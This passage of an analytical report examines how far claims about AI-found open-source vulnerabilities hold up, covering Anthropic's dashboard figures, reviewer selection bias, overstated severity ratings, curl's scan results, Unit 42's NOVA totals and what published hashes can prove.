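| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Before a finding goes to maintainers, one of six security firms normally reproduces it, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes the report. Some maintainers ask for findings without waiting for this review, and Anthropic sends those directly. By November, only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings the firms had judged valid had gone to maintainers. Anthropic attributes this to a lack of capacity, so much of the drop from candidates to reports comes from a shortage of reviewers rather than from false findings.

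The number of patches is also a poor measure of how many reports are real. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the reported findings by November, but the others may be false, trivial or still waiting for a fix. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Some duplicates were identified only after they had been reported. the-geek.ru's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* puts the number of unreviewed reports at almost 5,000 in October. The November total is lower, at 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to be duplicates, along with some it had withdrawn.

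*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public list of 7,349 findings, or 23 percent. Anthropic uses the label for findings that match another of its own, so the duplicates inflate the number of bugs but don't make any of the findings false. VulnCheck instead sees them as a reason to doubt the share of findings that Anthropic calls valid, and as a sign that other people had found the bugs first.

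### What a crash settles

In early 2026, Anthropic searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to AddressSanitizer's ability to separate real memory errors from imagined ones. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) count 22 vulnerabilities among the bugs (20 percent of the reports). Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity (12.5 percent of the reports).

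A sanitizer can determine whether a memory error exists because the rule it checks doesn't depend on what the developers intended. The error's severity depends on how people use the software and how much control an attacker has over the misused memory, which a sanitizer doesn't measure. The sanitizer also stops the program at the first forbidden operation, so its report doesn't show what the program would have done next.

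When a suspected bug doesn't cause a crash, someone has to judge whether it is a bug. Suppose anyone with a link to a note can read it without a password. The software may be missing a check, or the developers may have intended sharing to work that way.

Even a clear mistake may not be a vulnerability. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, curl's developers treat a problem as "just a bug" if its security risk is below their lowest severity level. One such problem was in the function that checks whether a website's certificate matches its name. A certificate for "*.example.com" should not cover the name ".example.com", but curl accepted it. The internet's naming system does not allow names that begin with a dot, so an attack would normally require access to the victim's machine. The curl team fixed the function in December 2025 but refused to give the bug a CVE number. The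 person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which handles such disputes. MITRE agreed with the curl team in June 2026.

### Precision and the choice of reports to review

Precision, the share of a tool's reports that are real, can be calculated only for reports that somebody has reviewed. For Anthropic's scans, it was 90.8 percent in May (1,726 of 1,900 reviewed reports) and 94.2 percent in November (6,009 of 6,376).

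Of the 23,019 candidates, 1,726 have been reviewed and found valid. The valid share of all candidates is therefore between 7.5 percent, if every unreviewed candidate is false, and 99.2 percent, if every one is real. Narrowing this range requires assuming that the reviewed candidates resemble the others.

The choice of candidates can make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates. For 300 of them it has a crash, and 95 percent of these are real. It found the other 700 only by reading the code, and 30 percent of these are real. If reviewers check 200 of the candidates with crashes, they will report a precision of about 95 percent. But the precision for all 1,000 is

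(0.95 × 300 + 0.30 × 700) / 1,000 = 49.5 percent.

Anthropic's reviewers did not work from a random sample either. In May, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical, or 27 percent. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, which is about 92 percent of all the candidates reviewed at that point. They had therefore checked 28 percent of the candidates in the top two categories and less than 1 percent of the rest. (The 1,752 include a few that Anthropic assessed itself, so these shares are approximate.)

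Echo, the company that compared three models' findings, similarly objected that the 90.8 percent may describe only the best candidates, Help Net Security reports. The figure could also be too low for the full set of candidates if minor bugs are easier to identify correctly than serious ones. A random sample of only 400 candidates would settle the question, with a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points.

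About 20,000 of the other 21,119 candidates had not been seen by anyone outside Anthropic. Echo counts all 21,119 as unreviewed by outsiders, but that includes 1,129 unreviewed reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers, who had at least had the chance to examine them. The same calculation for November gives about 28,000, or three quarters of all candidates.

Under the firms' definition, Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone has already reported the bug or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The 94.2 percent therefore measures how often the model described a real problem. The share of findings that are new and worth fixing must be lower, but Anthropic does not publish it.

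### Severity ratings

Carlini and colleagues reported in April that expert reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89 percent of 198 reports. The two ratings were within one level in 98 percent. If the 89 percent rate held for the more serious findings, about nine in ten of those the model rated high or critical would have stayed in those two categories.

Later reviews found less agreement. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, but the reviewers judged only 1,094 to be high or critical (62 percent of those assessed, or 69 percent of the real ones). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, but the maintainers only 51.3 percent.

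Echo examined 27 findings with CVE numbers. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating. Of all 27, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. One of the overstated findings was in Temporal Server, software that runs automated workflows. The model described an attacker who could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The source code alone may not show who normally holds such a credential.

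Part of the overstatement comes from how reports are chosen for review. If reviewers mostly check findings that the model rated high or critical, they will see many that deserved a lower rating, but few serious bugs that the model wrongly rated low. The maintainers' ratings show that the model's top categories contain many less serious bugs, but they are much weaker evidence that the model overstates severity in general.

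### One scan of curl

Few programs written in C have had more testing than curl. Its developers have fuzzed it for years, run conventional code analyzers on it and had several paid audits. By May 2026 they had also used AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, which led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months and probably uncovered a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access was delayed. Instead, someone who already had access scanned curl and sent him a report, which he received on May 6. The report covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had checked each one by rereading the source code.

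The curl security team examined the five reported vulnerabilities for several hours and accepted one, which it rated low severity. Three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

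Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. But he wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than traditional analyzers, and that any project that has never used them will probably find a huge number of problems when it first does.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that security specialists disagreed about the result. Some thought it reflected the quality of curl's code, and pointed to the more than 270 vulnerabilities Mozilla had found in Firefox with the same model. Others replied that a model as strong as Anthropic claimed should have found more. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said that several organizations with access to Mythos Preview had told him of results similar to curl's.

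One reader of Stenberg's blog suggested that the earlier tools might have had more runs or better prompts. Another asked whether Stenberg could run Mythos Preview on an older version of curl. That would have been a fairer comparison because, as Stenberg acknowledged, the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. He left that test to others. A single scan of code that rival tools had just cleaned up can't show whether Mythos Preview is better or worse than they are, but it is good evidence that a model's "confirmed" vulnerabilities may not survive a maintainer's review.

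### What curl has published since

On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw she had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning open-source projects. Stenberg calls it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. It occurs when curl uploads data over HTTP/2 and the server breaks off the transfer in a particular way. curl then uses memory it has already released, and a malicious server could in theory exploit this to run its own code on the user's machine.

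The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They rated it high rather than critical because an attack depends on many conditions, such as the size of the upload and the exact arrangement of memory. An attempted attack would most likely just crash the program. The May scan had also covered curl's HTTP/2 code and reported no memory errors. If the flaw was already there, the scan missed it, which supports the readers who thought one scan was too few.

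A larger scan produced much less impressive results. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, rating one medium and the rest low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the team's initial verdicts.

| | Mythos Preview scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 4 |

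Of the 45 November reports, 41 identified real problems. That is a precision of 91 percent for bugs, close to Anthropic's 94.2 percent for its reviewed findings, but precision for vulnerabilities was only 11 percent. One of the four reports that did not describe a bug recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The team judged all 45 reports, so the figures have no selection bias within the batch, but they come from one unusually well-tested project.

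Anthropic's own check of OSS Scanner gave a better result. According to the-geek.ru, only one of the 97 critical and high-severity findings it examined, from 48 projects, was a false positive. None of curl's 45 findings was rated critical or high, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate findings like curl's are.

The curl team had also recently raised its requirements for calling something a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the 11 percent. Stenberg argues that each new CVE number creates work for security teams around the world, so a project should not issue one for a problem that will never affect anybody. Even so, 80 percent of OSS Scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of the other vulnerability reports curl received in 2026. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and may reconsider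 curl's participation if this continues.

curl now has more trouble with the volume of AI-written reports than with their accuracy. In 2025, according to Willison in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Stenberg was banning people who submitted worthless ones. He says that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, but that the number of accurate ones has overwhelmed the team. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July to let its maintainers rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to submit reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, which also lets outsiders read the evidence and dispute a verdict.

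### NOVA's 14,090 findings

Outsiders can check far less about NOVA, a system built by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* reports that NOVA read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. NOVA's own validation process confirmed each one. As of August 2026, Unit 42 had not named any affected project, published a CVE number or said when it had reported the flaws to maintainers.

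Of the findings, 1,121, or 8 percent, were of kinds that fuzzers handle well, such as memory errors and exhausted resources. Most of the others were flaws such as missing permission checks, which usually need human judgement. Many of the projects were in languages such as JavaScript, PHP and Python, where memory errors are rare, so the remaining 92 percent does not measure what fuzzing missed.

A little outside evidence supports the claim. Unit 42 matched 85 of the findings to flaws in public records, most of which appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA had found the flaw. If the matches are correct, other people confirmed these findings. But they are only 0.6 percent of all the findings and are not a random sample.

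The total of 14,090 may also count some flaws many times. NOVA produced 1,280 findings about flaws in software packages and another 4,141 about applications that use a vulnerable package. If the total includes those 4,141, then 29 percent of it represents applications affected by a package's flaw rather than separate flaws. Warning the developers of each affected application can be useful, but fixing one package may resolve several of these findings.

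The number of serious findings depends on the version of CVSS, the standard scale for severity. Somewhat more than a quarter of NOVA's findings were rated high or critical under version 3.1, and almost two fifths were under version 4.0.

A larger total from Anthropic has a similar weakness. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The number comes from a survey of some partners, so outsiders can't check how each partner verified its findings or removed duplicates.

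### What a published hash proves

In April, Anthropic published hashes for some of the unpatched vulnerabilities it had found. A hash is a code computed from a document, and it works as proof because changing a single character of the document produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to find another document with the same code.

Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its report on the note parser on March 1. The maintainers fix the bug in May, and the developer publishes the report in June. Anyone can then compute the report's hash and compare it with the one from March. If the hashes match, the developer had this exact report by March 1, before the maintainers fixed the bug.

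Anthropic's public list contains such hashes for findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Each hash covers a document with the project's name, the code version, a description, steps to reproduce the bug, severity ratings and a hash of the file that demonstrates the bug. Anthropic publishes the document when the private disclosure period ends.

A matching hash does not prove that the bug is real, since a false report can be hashed too. It also does not show whether a model found the bug, how many runs the search took, or whether anyone else already knew about it. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

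A hash also does not prove when it was created. The dates in Anthropic's list come from the company's records, and some may be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first published it. An outsider can rely only on the date of an independent copy. For example, a mailing-list message from Openwall (2026), dated May 23, preserves the totals the dashboard showed at the time.

A dishonest developer could publish hashes of 100 guesses and later reveal only the ten that were right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping every hash in the list, even when it withdraws a finding. VulnCheck counts 419 withdrawn findings, but some may have been correct, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the report changes its hash. The list covers only 19 percent of the 37,966 candidates, so it provides no evidence about the rest.

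Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Public vulnerability records offer a more independent check. VulnCheck is highly critical of Anthropic's claims, but by November it had traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, using sources such as CVE records and changes to Linux. These CVEs are strong evidence that Anthropic has found hundreds of real vulnerabilities, though not that most of its candidates are real.

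From 2027, outsiders will be able to check some findings sooner. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish high and critical vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. The new deadline does not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner.
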